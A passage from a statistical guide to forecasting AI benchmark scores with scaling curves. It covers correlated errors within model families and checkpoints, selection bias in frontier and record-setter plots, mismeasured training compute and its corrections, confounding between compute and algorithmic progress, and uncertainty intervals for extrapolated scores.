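A forecaster fitting a scaling curve needs to know r_e, the correlation between the residuals of two models from the same family. Agreement on individual questions isn't quite the same, because any two competent models would agree to some extent. The forecaster can estimate r_e by splitting the residual variance into a part between families and a part within them. If family averages vary around the curve with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, and models vary around their family's average with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, then r_e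 = 3.9²/(3.9² + 3.2²) ≈ 0.6.

### What shared errors do to the slope

The error in a fitted slope is a weighted sum of the models' errors:

$$\hat b - b = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)\,\varepsilon_i}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}$$

Squaring this and averaging over fresh draws of the errors gives each model's own variance, which is all the ordinary formula counts, plus a product for every pair of models whose errors are correlated. With equal families of g models, the pairs multiply the slope's variance by

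$$1 + (g-1)\,r_x\,r_e$$

Here r_x is the correlation of compute within families, defined as the average product of two members' deviations from the mean x, divided by the average squared deviation. It equals 1 if all members of each family used the same compute, and is near 0 if one member's compute does not help predict another's.

Take 30 models in six families of five, with r_e = 0.6:

| r_x | Slope variance multiplied by | Ordinary standard error too small by a factor of |
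|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.48 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

When r_x is 1, the 30 models give about as much information as nine independent ones. The ordinary formula does a little worse than the table indicates, because shared errors pull the fitted line towards whole families and shrink the residuals. At r_x = 1 this makes the estimate of s about 9% too low, so in total the standard error is too small by a factor of 2.0.

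When r_x is near 0, the formula's variance is about right for the slope only. The variance of the curve's height at the average compute is still 3.4 times what the formula gives, and a forecast needs both the height and the slope.

Fine-tunes normally have r_x = 1, so collecting more of them hardly helps. A group of g models with the same compute gives as much information as g/(1 + (g − 1)r_e) independent models. If r_e were 0.6, the 197 variants of Llama 3 8B in Zhang and colleagues' data for early 2025 would count as about 1.7 independent models, and adding thousands more would barely change that.

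### Checkpoints of one training run

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint has a compute value and a score, so a single run can supply dozens of data points.

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, found that checkpoints make forecasts of training loss more accurate. Using losses from 485 pretrained models in more than 40 families, they fitted the loss formula to all but the largest model in each family by ordinary least squares, then predicted the largest model's loss. Fits that used most of each run predicted it much more accurately than fits that used only the end. In some families, however, leaving out the start of training helped. For Pythia and OPT, for example, the error was above 15% with all the checkpoints and 4% to 10% without the first 10 billion tokens.

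Checkpoints from the same training run aren't independent, but the method treats each one as a separate model. They help because they show how loss falls as the amount of training text grows, which may be hard to see from a few finished runs. They can't show how another run of the same recipe would have turned out. Choshen and colleagues report that repeat runs can differ by up to about 4% in loss, and presumably most checkpoints in a run share its deviation. One anomalous run, such as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, could spoil a fit, and cross-validation within the family didn't detect it. Choshen and colleagues recommend using at least five models, preferably of different sizes.

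Suppose a team has four runs with 50 checkpoints each, and r_e is again 0.6. Model size is constant within a run, so r_x is 1 for the effect of size. The ordinary variance estimate is then too small by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.6 = 30.4, and the standard error by a factor of 5.5. For the effect of more text, r_x is slightly negative if every run saves checkpoints at the same token counts, so the ordinary standard error is too large. But that holds only if a run's luck shifts all its checkpoints by the same amount. Luck that drifts during training would affect this slope too.

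A checkpoint also isn't quite the same as a finished model trained on that much text, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. The back-tests have the same dependence as the fits, because Choshen and colleagues scored each forecast on several late checkpoints of the largest model. Each family therefore provides roughly one independent test.

### One question set for every model

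Every model on a benchmark answers the same questions. Suppose the benchmark's 200 questions are a little easier than the larger pool they represent. All the models then score too high, but the fit absorbs the difference into its constant term and the residuals do not change, so the points can lie very close to a curve that is in the wrong place.

In Miller's example, the choice of 200 questions contributes a standard error of 2.0 points. If that error shifted every model's score equally, the standard error of the line fitted to nine models would rise from 1.0 to 2.2 points at the centre and from 2.5 to 3.2 points at x = 26. Testing more models would not reduce the error from the choice of questions.

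The shift matters only if the benchmark stands for a broader skill, or if its maintainers are about to replace the questions.

The slope mostly survives because it depends on differences between models. Miller gives the variance of a difference between two scores as

$$\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. With equal standard errors and ρ = 0.5, sharing the questions halves the variance. The cancellation is incomplete, however. A batch of extra-easy questions does nothing for a model that would have solved almost everything anyway, and too many very hard ones flatten the top of the curve.

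Since the constant term absorbs what all models share, only the extra similarity within a family counts towards r_e. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, Yang and Chen found a typical correlation of 0.71 between the overall scores of models in one family and 0.50 between models from different providers. Removing the common part leaves (0.71 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or about 0.4. This estimate covers only the noise from the choice of questions, and real differences in quality between base models add to r_e.

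The correlation between models' errors also depends on whether questions are redrawn individually or in blocks. For five variants of a smaller Qwen model, Yang and Chen averaged MMLU and GSM8K with equal weight. When they redrew individual questions, the variants' average scores had a correlation of 0.46. GSM8K has about a tenth as many questions as MMLU, so it accounted for 91% of the noise, and the variants agreed much less on it. When they redrew MMLU's 57 subjects as whole blocks, most of the noise came from MMLU and the correlation was 0.92.

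Benchmark questions can also be related to each other. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for this grouping made a model's standard error 3.05 times as large as the formula for independent questions gave, so the 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which translates 250 maths problems into ten languages, and 1.10 for the reading test RACE-H. A forecaster who weights models by sampling variance should calculate it from these larger standard errors.

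### Models released close together

Techniques spread between developers within months. If several developers adopt a better training method in the same half-year, their models all score above the long-run trend. A family label doesn't capture this shared deviation because the models come from different companies.

Suppose the errors in a plot against release date have a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring models, 0.36 between second neighbours, and so on. The ordinary standard error of the slope is then too small by a factor of about 1.7 for 17 evenly spaced models, and the factor approaches 2 for a long series. Interpolated daily series are an extreme case of correlated errors because they repeat each record many times. Adding releases within the same period doesn't make the slope much more certain if they only fill the gaps between correlated neighbours.

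### Families that improve at different rates

A family can also have its own slope, so that its models gain more or less than others from the same increase in scale.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, estimated how much slopes vary across more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They fitted an average line plus a random shift and a random slope for each benchmark, contributor, architecture and type of post-training, and for combinations of these. The slopes' standard deviation was 94% of their average. The published variances imply an average gain of about 11 points for each tenfold increase in scale, with a standard deviation of about 10. If slopes are normally distributed, roughly one combination in seven has a negative slope.

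Scale here means the number of parameters, not training compute, and the relation between the two differs between model families. To train a model with ten times the parameters, a developer that uses the same text for every size needs ten times the compute, while one that keeps the tokens per parameter fixed needs a hundred times. In the second case, a gain of 11 points per tenfold increase in parameters is 5.5 points per tenfold increase in compute. This difference may explain some of the variation in slopes.

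The 94% also overstates the problem for someone forecasting a single benchmark, because 30% of the slope variance came from differences between benchmarks. Contributors accounted for 17%, architectures for 13%, and combinations of the two for 6%. These last three sources alone give slopes a standard deviation of about 57% of the average slope. An average slope from six families would have a standard error of at least 23% of its value, however many models each family contained.

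These estimates are rough. The study sorted the models into 878 contributor groups with about five models each, so the data provide little information about any single contributor's slope. Hardy and colleagues also assumed that a group's shift and its slope are unrelated, because the fit failed when they relaxed this assumption.

Hardy and colleagues found a much steadier slope for a general ability that they extracted from answers to individual questions. It scored 0.97 on their reliability scale from 0 to 1, against 0.53 for raw scores. But the variance behind the 0.97 comes from refitting on different samples of questions, so it reflects the choice of questions more than whether families share a slope. They caution that the two figures aren't directly interchangeable.

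### Fits that allow for shared errors

Generalised least squares extends weighted least squares to correlated errors. Let Ω be the full covariance matrix of the errors, with r_e s² in the entry for every pair of models in one family. The fit is

$$\hat w = (X'\Omega^{-1}X)^{-1}X'\Omega^{-1}y, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat w) = (X'\Omega^{-1}X)^{-1}$$

When all families are the same size, this is the same as subtracting a fixed fraction of its family's average from every score and every term, then fitting by ordinary least squares. The fraction is 1 − √((1 − r_e)/(1 + (g − 1)r_e)), or 66% in the example with 30 models. The fit therefore relies more on comparisons within families, where the shared error cancels.

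A forecaster can go further and give each family its own constant, which uses only comparisons within families. The next table gives the true standard error of the slope for the 30 models, as a multiple of what the ordinary formula reports when s is known:

| r_x | Ordinary fit | Generalised least squares | Separate constant for each family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 1.84 | no estimate |
| 0.5 | 1.48 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
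| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Generalised least squares looks best if there is a good value for r_e and a family's position above or below the curve is unrelated to its compute. The second condition may well be false. If the developers with the most compute also have the best data, comparisons between families attribute to compute gains that came from data. Fitting a separate constant for each family avoids this bias, but it needs families with several sizes, so sets of fine-tunes from a single base contribute nothing to the slope. It also does not predict how high a new developer's curve will be. The slopes within and between families are worth calculating separately, because a large gap between them is a warning against pooling.

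A mixed model treats the family constants, and often the slopes too, as draws from a distribution, as Hardy and colleagues did. When it forecasts a new family, it can add the spread between families to the uncertainty. For a family with only one or two known models, it combines their scores with estimates from other families. Choshen and colleagues tried a simple version of this borrowing for loss. They took the constants for model size from an earlier study and fitted the rest to models of a single size. Using checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, they predicted the 7-billion one to within 1%. For OPT's 175-billion-parameter model, the error was 37% when they started from 8.7 billion parameters and still 15% from 30 billion. Six families are very few for estimating how much slopes vary.

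Clustered standard errors leave the ordinary fit alone and correct only its uncertainty, as robust errors do for unequal variance. The middle of the sandwich formula becomes a sum over families, where X_f and r_f hold the rows and residuals of family f:

$$\sum_f X_f'\,r_f\,r_f'\,X_f$$

Cluster-robust standard errors, with models grouped by family, allow any pattern of correlation within a family and don't require a value for the within-family error correlation r_e. They do require many families, and a common rule of thumb is 40 or more. With six families of fine-tunes at evenly spaced levels of compute, the formula gives a standard error about 26% too small, and still about 18% too small after the usual small-sample correction. In that case it is simpler to average each family into one point and fit a line to the six averages. The slope is the same, and its 95% interval extends 2.78 standard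 errors each way because only four degrees of freedom are left.

The forecaster can also resample by family, drawing whole families at random with replacement, keeping all the models in each, refitting the curve and repeating. This works for any curve, including ones that aren't linear in their weights. But with six families, each resample contains only about four different families on average, and a third of the resamples leave out the family with the largest models. Fits to those resamples extrapolate further than the original fit did, so the interval can be erratic.

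Leaving out one family at a time tests how well the trend predicts a developer it hasn't seen. Leaving out single models doesn't, because their siblings stay in the fit. Suppose a flexible curve passes through the average score of five fine-tunes whose errors have a correlation of r_e = 0.6, and s is the standard deviation of a single model's error. If one fine-tune is left out, the average of the other four typically misses it by 0.71s. The average of all five typically misses a model from a new family, trained with the same compute, by 1.30s.

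In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) held out whole model families to test methods that predict a model's full benchmark score from its answers to a small share of the questions. The gap between the best methods narrowed, though their own generally stayed ahead. They also kept copies of one model with different sampling settings on the same side of each split. Their results support this procedure, but they don't show how far scaling curves transfer between families, because the test involves no compute trend.

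### Fitting only the record-setters

Many trends over time, including Epoch AI's frontier trend, use only models that set a record when they came out. This removes most of the near-duplicates in a crowded dataset, but it introduces another form of dependence.

A running maximum favours lucky scores. Suppose ten successive models have the same true score of 50%, with independent errors of 3 points. The expected record is 50% after the first model, 51.7% after the second, 53.5% after the fifth and 54.6% after the tenth, so the plot shows progress even though the models have not improved. When models are improving, the bias matters less, and at a steady rate of releases it mainly raises the whole line. If releases become more frequent, each later record is picked from more scores, so it tends to be luckier and the trend looks too steep.

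Plotting only record scores also correlates errors that were independent. Suppose one model has a true score of 50% and the next 52%, again with errors of 3 points. The second model sets a record 68% of the time. In those cases, its score is on average 1.1 points too high, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.35, because the higher the first model's error, the higher the second's must be to set a record. In the other 32% of cases, the first model remains the record, with a score that is on average 2.4 points too high. Record scores always rise, so they scatter less around a fitted line than the full set of scores.

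Developers make a similar selection before release. Yang and Chen cite a documented case in which Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and released the best. If 27 variants are equally good, the best score is on average 2.0 × √(1 − ρ) standard errors too high, where ρ is the correlation between their scores. This excess is 1.5 standard errors when ρ is 0.46 and 0.6 when ρ is 0.92. More similar variants therefore inflate the best score less, but they add less information to a fit.

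Yang and Chen compared 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, and 391 of the gaps were too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better. The median gap was 0.17 standard errors. When the top two models are this close, which one becomes a point on a frontier plot is nearly random.

A forecast of the best score anyone will report should include the effect of luck, so it should allow for the number of future attempts. A trend meant to track what models can really do is safer if the models are chosen by a rule that ignores the score, such as taking each developer's largest release of the year. If the models were already chosen because they set records, retesting them on new questions removes the part of their luck that came from the original questions.

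## When compute is mismeasured or stands in for time

Ordinary least squares assumes that log compute is known exactly and that all the error is in the scores. This is nearly true in a controlled suite, where the team counts its own operations. Many commercial developers do not publish compute figures, however, so forecasters have to use estimates. Errors in scores only make the fitted slope uncertain, but errors in compute also make it too flat on average.

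### How far off compute estimates can be

If Epoch AI can't count a model's operations, it estimates compute from chip-time. This often means assuming the utilisation rate (the share of peak speed that the chips reach), which is typically 30% to 50% for large runs. For the image model iGPT-L, OpenAI disclosed only that training took roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, and got 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 0.22 orders of magnitude higher.

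The inputs are often guesses as well. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and a training run of 90 to 165 days (both 10th to 90th percentile). An H100 does at most about 10^15 operations a second, so the geometric midpoints of both ranges and 40% utilisation give about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Mertens and colleagues' figure for the same model, 10^27.6, is 15 times as high. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would perform only about a third of that many operations.

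Epoch AI labels the entries in its database by confidence. "Confident" means a 90% interval extending a factor of 3 either way, "likely" a factor of 10 and "speculative" a factor of 31. GPT-4 is labeled speculative. If the errors are normal on the log scale, these intervals correspond to standard deviations of about 0.30, 0.61 and 0.91 orders of magnitude. Each label describes the least certain of a model's compute, size and dataset figures, so the compute figure may be more certain than the label indicates.

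Epoch AI infers some models' compute from their benchmark scores, and these estimates can't be used in a scaling fit. They place the models close to the old curve by construction, so including them makes the trend look tighter than it is. Epoch AI marks these entries so that analysts can filter them out.

### Why the slope flattens

Suppose the true trend is y = a + bx + ε, but the forecaster has only x_rec = x + u, where the error u is unrelated to x and to ε. Write V for the variance of true log compute across the models and U for the variance of u. The least-squares slope is the covariance of the two plotted quantities divided by the variance of the horizontal one. The error u adds nothing to the covariance, but it does add to the variance:

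$$\hat b \to \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x + u,\ y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x + u)} = b\,\frac{V}{V + U}$$

The models with the highest recorded compute include a disproportionate number of overestimates. Their true compute is on average lower than recorded, so their scores are lower than the recorded compute would predict, which pulls down the right end of the fitted line. Underestimates raise the left end in the same way, so the line is flatter. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* calls the factor V/(V + U) the reliability ratio. Noisy losses cause the same flattening in two-step fits, as described earlier.

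The next table shows how much of the slope remains if every model in the sample has the same label. Spread is the standard deviation of true log compute.

| Label | Standard deviation of the error | Slope kept, spread 1.0 | Slope kept, spread 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.30 | 92% | 64% |
| Likely | 0.61 | 73% | 30% |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 55% | 16% |

As with noisy losses, a wider range of compute helps, but collecting more models doesn't. The nine made-up models have a spread of 1.3, so errors of 0.30 would lower the forecast at x = 26 only from 76% to about 74%. If the compute figures for all nine were speculative estimates, the forecast would fall to around 65%, below what the largest model has already scored.

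On a sigmoid, the noise blurs the curve sideways, so the rise looks gentler and seems to start earlier.

### When the formula does not apply

Sometimes the truth varies around the recorded value instead of the other way round. Suppose a team records the planned budget for each run, and crashes and restarts make the actual use a little higher or lower. Then x = x_rec + u, where u is unrelated to the plan, and substituting gives

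$$y = a + b\,x_{rec} + (bu + \varepsilon)$$

Using a group average in place of individual measurements makes the points scatter more but doesn't bias the slope. Statisticians call this kind of error Berkson error. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a case from radon research, in which researchers assigned the area average to people who had no measurement of their own.

Epoch AI does something similar when it fills in a missing utilisation rate from comparable models. A misreported chip count, by contrast, is the kind of error that flattens the fitted trend. Real compute estimates contain both kinds of error, so the table is closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

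An error shared by all of one developer's models, such as a wrong utilisation rate, shifts them by the same amount along the compute axis, so the slope within that family does not change.

### Corrections

*Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* describes two methods that need only an assumed value for U. Biomedical researchers rarely correct for measurement error, although it is common in their data.

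Regression calibration multiplies each recorded value's distance from the average by V/(V + U), where V is the variance of true log compute and U is the variance of the recording errors, and then fits the trend as usual. Suppose recorded log compute has a variance of 0.25 and the fitted slope is 7.7 points per tenfold increase. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, then U is 0.09, V is 0.16, and the corrected slope is 7.7/0.64 = 12. An assumed standard deviation of 0.2 would give about 9, and 0.4 would give about 21. When compute spans a narrow range, the size of the correction depends mostly on the guess about U.

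Simulation-extrapolation adds extra noise to the data to measure how the slope changes. In the same example, the slope is 7.7 as recorded, 5.6 after adding noise with variance U, and 4.5 after adding 2U. The analyst fits a curve to these slopes and extends it back to zero noise. A parabola through the three values gives 10.6, which recovers most but not all of the lost slope.

Drawing a compute value for every model from its interval, refitting the line each time and reporting the spread of slopes is risky, because the draws add noise to values that already contain some. In the example, the average slope would be 5.6, even further from 12. The draws have to take the scores into account too, for instance in a Bayesian model that treats each model's true compute as an unknown. Monte Carlo draws work well for estimating compute spending. Epoch AI uses them to carry uncertainty about utilisation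 and chip prices into its estimates, and for the video model Hailuo 02 it gives a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million.

Errors-in-variables regression puts both kinds of error into the fit. An error u in log compute moves a point off the line by bu, so a straight-line fit minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{(y_i - a - b\,x_{rec,i})^2}{s^2 + b^2 U_i}$$

Models with published compute have U_i near zero and get more weight in the fit. The variance s² has to include real differences between models as well as sampling noise. If it is too small, the fit treats the scatter as error in compute and makes the line too steep.

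### The pairs-of-models debate

A widely discussed 2022 LessWrong post, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, seemed to show that there was no trend to fit. It compared the scores of successive models on dozens of tasks to test whether the tasks that improved most in one step also improved most in the next. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, the gains from a small model to a 7-billion-parameter one did not predict the gains from there to 280 billion. The result was the same on BIG-bench and on MMLU, and from Gopher to its successor Chinchilla. For Google's PaLM, which went from 8 to 62 to 540 billion parameters, the R² between the gains in the two steps was 0.04.

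One reply objected that the tasks were noisy, that a single pair of models is one observation however many tasks it covers, and that a step of about one order of magnitude is too short to reveal a trend. The author answered that noise alone can't explain a correlation of zero, because pure noise should give a negative one. The middle model's score is added in the first gain and subtracted in the second, so a lucky middle score makes the first gain look large and the second small.

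Both points follow from a short calculation. Suppose each task has its own steady rate of improvement, so that its true gain is the same in both steps. Let λ be the standard deviation of the true gains across tasks and s the noise in each score. The correlation between the two measured gains is

$$\frac{\lambda^2 - s^2}{\lambda^2 + 2s^2}$$

The correlation is −0.5 when there are no real differences between tasks, as the author said. It is zero when λ, the size of the differences in true gains between tasks, equals s, the noise level per score. The author thought the two effects were unlikely to cancel every time, but they don't have to cancel exactly. With 60 tasks, a correlation between about −0.25 and 0.25 is hard to tell from zero, and any λ from 0.6s to 1.4s gives a correlation in that range. Many MMLU tasks have only around 100 questions, so a noise level of 5 points per score is realistic,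 and differences of 3 to 7 points in true gains are too.

The reply's point about range was also correct. If the trends were straight and the models were three times as far apart on the log axis, λ would triple, and a correlation of zero would become 0.73. The flattening here comes from noise in the first gain, which is on the horizontal axis. Errors in compute don't contribute to it, because all the tasks share the same models.

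A correlation also doesn't reflect the average gain. If every task gained about ten points per step with some random scatter, the post's method would show no correlation, yet a forecast of ten more points would do well. The post is good evidence that gains in one step are of little use for predicting which tasks will improve fastest in the next, but it is much weaker evidence against fitting a benchmark's overall score across many models.

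### Compute and release date rise together

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU than the company's much older GPT-3, though both used about the same training compute. The difference comes from better data and methods, which a plot of scores against compute leaves out.

Let q be the quality of a model's methods, measured as the orders of magnitude of compute they save. The true trend is then y = a + b(x + q), and a line fitted to x alone has the slope

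$$b\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, q)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}\right)$$

Later models have both more compute and better methods, so the covariance between the two is positive and the fitted slope is too steep. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5 times a year, and better methods have cut the compute needed for a given performance by 2 to 6 times a year. If every model in the sample sat exactly on both trends, the fitted slope would be 1.4 to 2.1 times the true one.

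The slope is less biased in a broader sample. If release dates have a standard deviation of one year, and compute has a standard deviation of 1.0 among models released at the same time, the slope is only 14% to 37% too steep. Errors in compute flatten the slope, so a pooled slope can come out about right by luck.

If compute and methods both keep improving at their past rates, a slope that combines their effects predicts next year's best models correctly. But suppose a tenfold increase in compute alone adds 6 points, methods keep improving enough to triple effective compute each year, and growth in compute slows from 0.70 to 0.35 orders of magnitude a year. The line fitted to past frontier models has a slope of about 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, so it predicts a gain of 3.5 points a year. The actual gain would be 5.0 points.

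Methods might improve more slowly if compute growth slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models better methods as the product of experiments, which themselves need compute. In this model, halving compute growth eventually halves the growth of the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so the mixed slope gives the right forecast. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, the model predicts a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. This result depends on compute being the bottleneck for research. When Whitfill, Snodin and Becker let the number of researchers matter too, and kept it growing, halving compute growth cut progress by about 45% instead of 50%. They leave out the possibility that AI systems speed up research without more compute.

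### Adding the date as a term

One fix is to fit score on both log compute and release date, but this assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how estimates of algorithmic progress can be biased if they don't. It examines a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that fitted language models' loss as a function of model size, dataset size and year.

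Developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If the best methods go with the biggest datasets, the fit credits data with some of the gain from methods, and progress in methods looks too slow. If a developer with good methods can win with less data, the bias reverses. In Whitfill's simulation, with true progress of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and hidden quality gave an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 gave 93%. (Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes seriously, since they depend on how much quality varies.)

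The 2024 study's exponent for data was about 0.04, compared with about 0.37 in experiments that held methods fixed. Taken at face value, the gap would mean the study overstated progress in methods by a factor of nine. Whitfill calls this estimate a first pass. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

Errors in the compute or data figures also shrink the slope more when the fit includes the date, because V is then only the variance left after removing the trend over time. If compute has a spread of 1.0 and a correlation of 0.8 with release date, V drops from 1.0 to 0.36, and errors of 0.30 leave the slope at 80% of its true size instead of 92%. The date term picks up the effect that the slope loses. Release dates are public and exact, which may be one reason they beat compute in two of the three routes that Pimpale and colleagues back-tested.

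### Slopes within a family and across families

Models in the same family share a training recipe, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of compute. Whitfill and colleagues compared time horizons with training compute in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, using a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark and one slope for all of them. Compute explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for the intercepts.

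The points levelled off at the top. Meta trained all the Llama 3.1 sizes on the same text, which gave the 8-billion-parameter model about 2,000 tokens per parameter, far more than is efficient. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. This moved the small models left the most, which straightened the line and raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

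The slope was 0.454 on log-log axes, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times longer. For OpenAI's models from 2018 to 2025, the horizon and the company's total research compute grew at nearly the same rate, so ten times the compute went with a horizon about ten times longer. The two measures of compute differ, but the gap between the results is far too large for that to explain. Most of the gain across years must have come from better methods and data, or from something else that changed with time.

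Whitfill and colleagues used the gap to estimate that progress in methods reduces the compute needed for the same horizon by a factor of about 3.5 each year, with a 95% interval from 2 to 37. They had only two model families, and they inferred the horizon from other benchmarks for most of the models. They also found signs that the slope gets smaller at high compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the same comparison with its capability index. Within three Llama families, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability on average. A single line fitted to all the models with known compute gives 0.51. That slope is 31% steeper, which is in the range the calculation above suggests for a broad sample.

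The estimate of progress in methods depends heavily on the choice of slope. The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 a year with the family slope, but 2.7 with the pooled slope. A slope that is too low raises the estimate in two ways: it attributes more of the gain to methods, and it makes each unit of that gain equivalent to more compute. Estimates also vary widely between individual families. The slope from Llama 2 implies a factor of 4 a year and the one from Llama 3.1 implies 20, and the researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

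All of these estimates assume that better methods shift the curve without changing its slope. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest otherwise. Replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the Transformer used in today's language models cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the reduction from all the methods tested exceeds a factor of 20,000, but the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP. If slopes change between generations, a slope fitted to one generation is wrong for the next, and there is no single correct way to divide a gain between compute and methods.

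In the 2026 essay, Epoch AI's Anson Ho estimates that progress in methods and data is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The estimate includes training after the main run.

### Compute that the axis leaves out

Most plots use pretraining compute, or a total that pretraining dominates. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models then cut the pretraining needed for a given performance to roughly a tenth. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training performs as well as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer post-training. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5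 and beat it on many tasks, so a curve fitted to earlier GPT models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4.5 would score higher.

Adding post-training compute to the total doesn't account for the gains from reasoning training. When post-training compute is 1% of pretraining compute, including it moves a model by 0.004 on the log axis, but the new techniques improve scores about as much as moving it a whole unit. Reasoning training needs its own term or its own line, as in Epoch AI's comparison of eight trends. This is difficult because developers publish very little about post-training compute. Chip-time is also a worse guide to post-training compute than to pretraining compute. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining.

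Distillation trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, so the small model's compute can be counted with or without the larger one's. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the teacher's compute. Adding the teacher's compute moves DistilBERT 1.5 orders of magnitude to the right along the compute axis, as far as the edge of Epoch AI's speculative interval. Plotting small distilled models at their own compute also flattens the slope within a family, because they score too high for their position.

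A training-compute axis leaves out the compute a model uses to answer, so one reasoning model can have several scores at the same x, depending on how long it is allowed to think. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord found that OpenAI's reasoning models typically needed 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more compute at answering time. A forecaster who mixes scores from different effort settings can therefore mistake the effect of longer thinking for that of better training. It is safer to hold answering compute constant, or at least to fit each effort setting separately.

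## Uncertainty ranges for an extrapolated score and how to test them

A forecaster who extends a fitted curve to a larger model can put two ranges around the predicted score. A confidence band covers only uncertainty about the curve, while a prediction interval also covers how far the new model's score may fall from the curve. In the nine-model example, the standard error at x = 26 was 2.5 points for the confidence band and 3.9 points for the prediction interval.

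Mistaking a confidence band for a prediction band does more harm as the data grow. The 95% confidence band from the nine models would contain the next model's score about 83% of the time. With ten models at each of the nine compute levels, the band would be about a quarter as wide and would contain the next score only 39% of the time. So a new score outside a narrow confidence band is not evidence that the trend has broken.

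Both ranges also assume that the chosen form is correct, so the ranges from a straight-line fit leave out the extra uncertainty that a quadratic fit would show.

### The delta method

For a curve that isn't a weighted sum of fixed terms, forecasters often use the delta method. The fit supplies a covariance matrix, Cov, for the estimated constants. The forecaster then works out how much the forecast changes when each constant changes slightly, and puts those slopes in a column J. The variance of the forecast is approximately

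$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat Q) \approx J'\,\mathrm{Cov}\,J$$

For a straight line with the terms 1 and (x − 23), J at x = 26 is (1, 3), and the formula gives the line's exact standard error, 2.5 points. For other curves, the formula is an approximation that works when the uncertainty in the constants is small.

The delta method works badly near a floor or ceiling. Suppose a line fitted to logits forecasts a score of 5%, with a standard error of 0.5 on the logit scale. The delta method gives a 95% range of 0.3% to 9.7%. Calculating the range in logits and converting its endpoints to scores gives 1.9% to 12.3%, which is more believable because a score this low has more room to rise than to fall.

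In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) used the delta method for two kinds of model that learn from captioned images. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and MaMMUT also learns to write the captions. They fitted the error rate on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, with a power law that includes an error floor and a shift for very small runs. The table compares three of their forecasts with the scores the models reached.

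| Model | Image-caption pairs seen | Forecast | 95% interval | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | 12.8 billion | 79.6% | 78.8% to 80.4% | 79.2% |
| MaMMUT L/14 | 12.8 billion | 82.0% | 81.5% to 82.6% | 80.3% |
| MaMMUT L/14 | 3 billion | 77.7% | 77.1% to 78.3% | 78.4% |

The second forecast missed by 1.7 points, three times the half-width of its interval. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the miss to repeated data. Their fits used runs of up to 3 billion pairs, about two passes through a dataset of 1.4 billion, while the 12.8 billion run made about nine passes. This explanation is plausible, but the CLIP model repeated the data just as often and its score fell inside the forecast interval. The third forecast was slightly too low, which heavy repetition can't explain.

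The intervals were probably too narrow for the purpose anyway, because they cover uncertainty about the curve but not the variation of a single model around it. ImageNet's test has 50,000 images, so sampling error near 80% accuracy is only about 0.2 percentage points, but training runs also differ from one another. The curve also follows the lowest error at each level of compute, so a model chosen in advance should usually do a little worse than the curve predicts.

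### Resampling models or residuals

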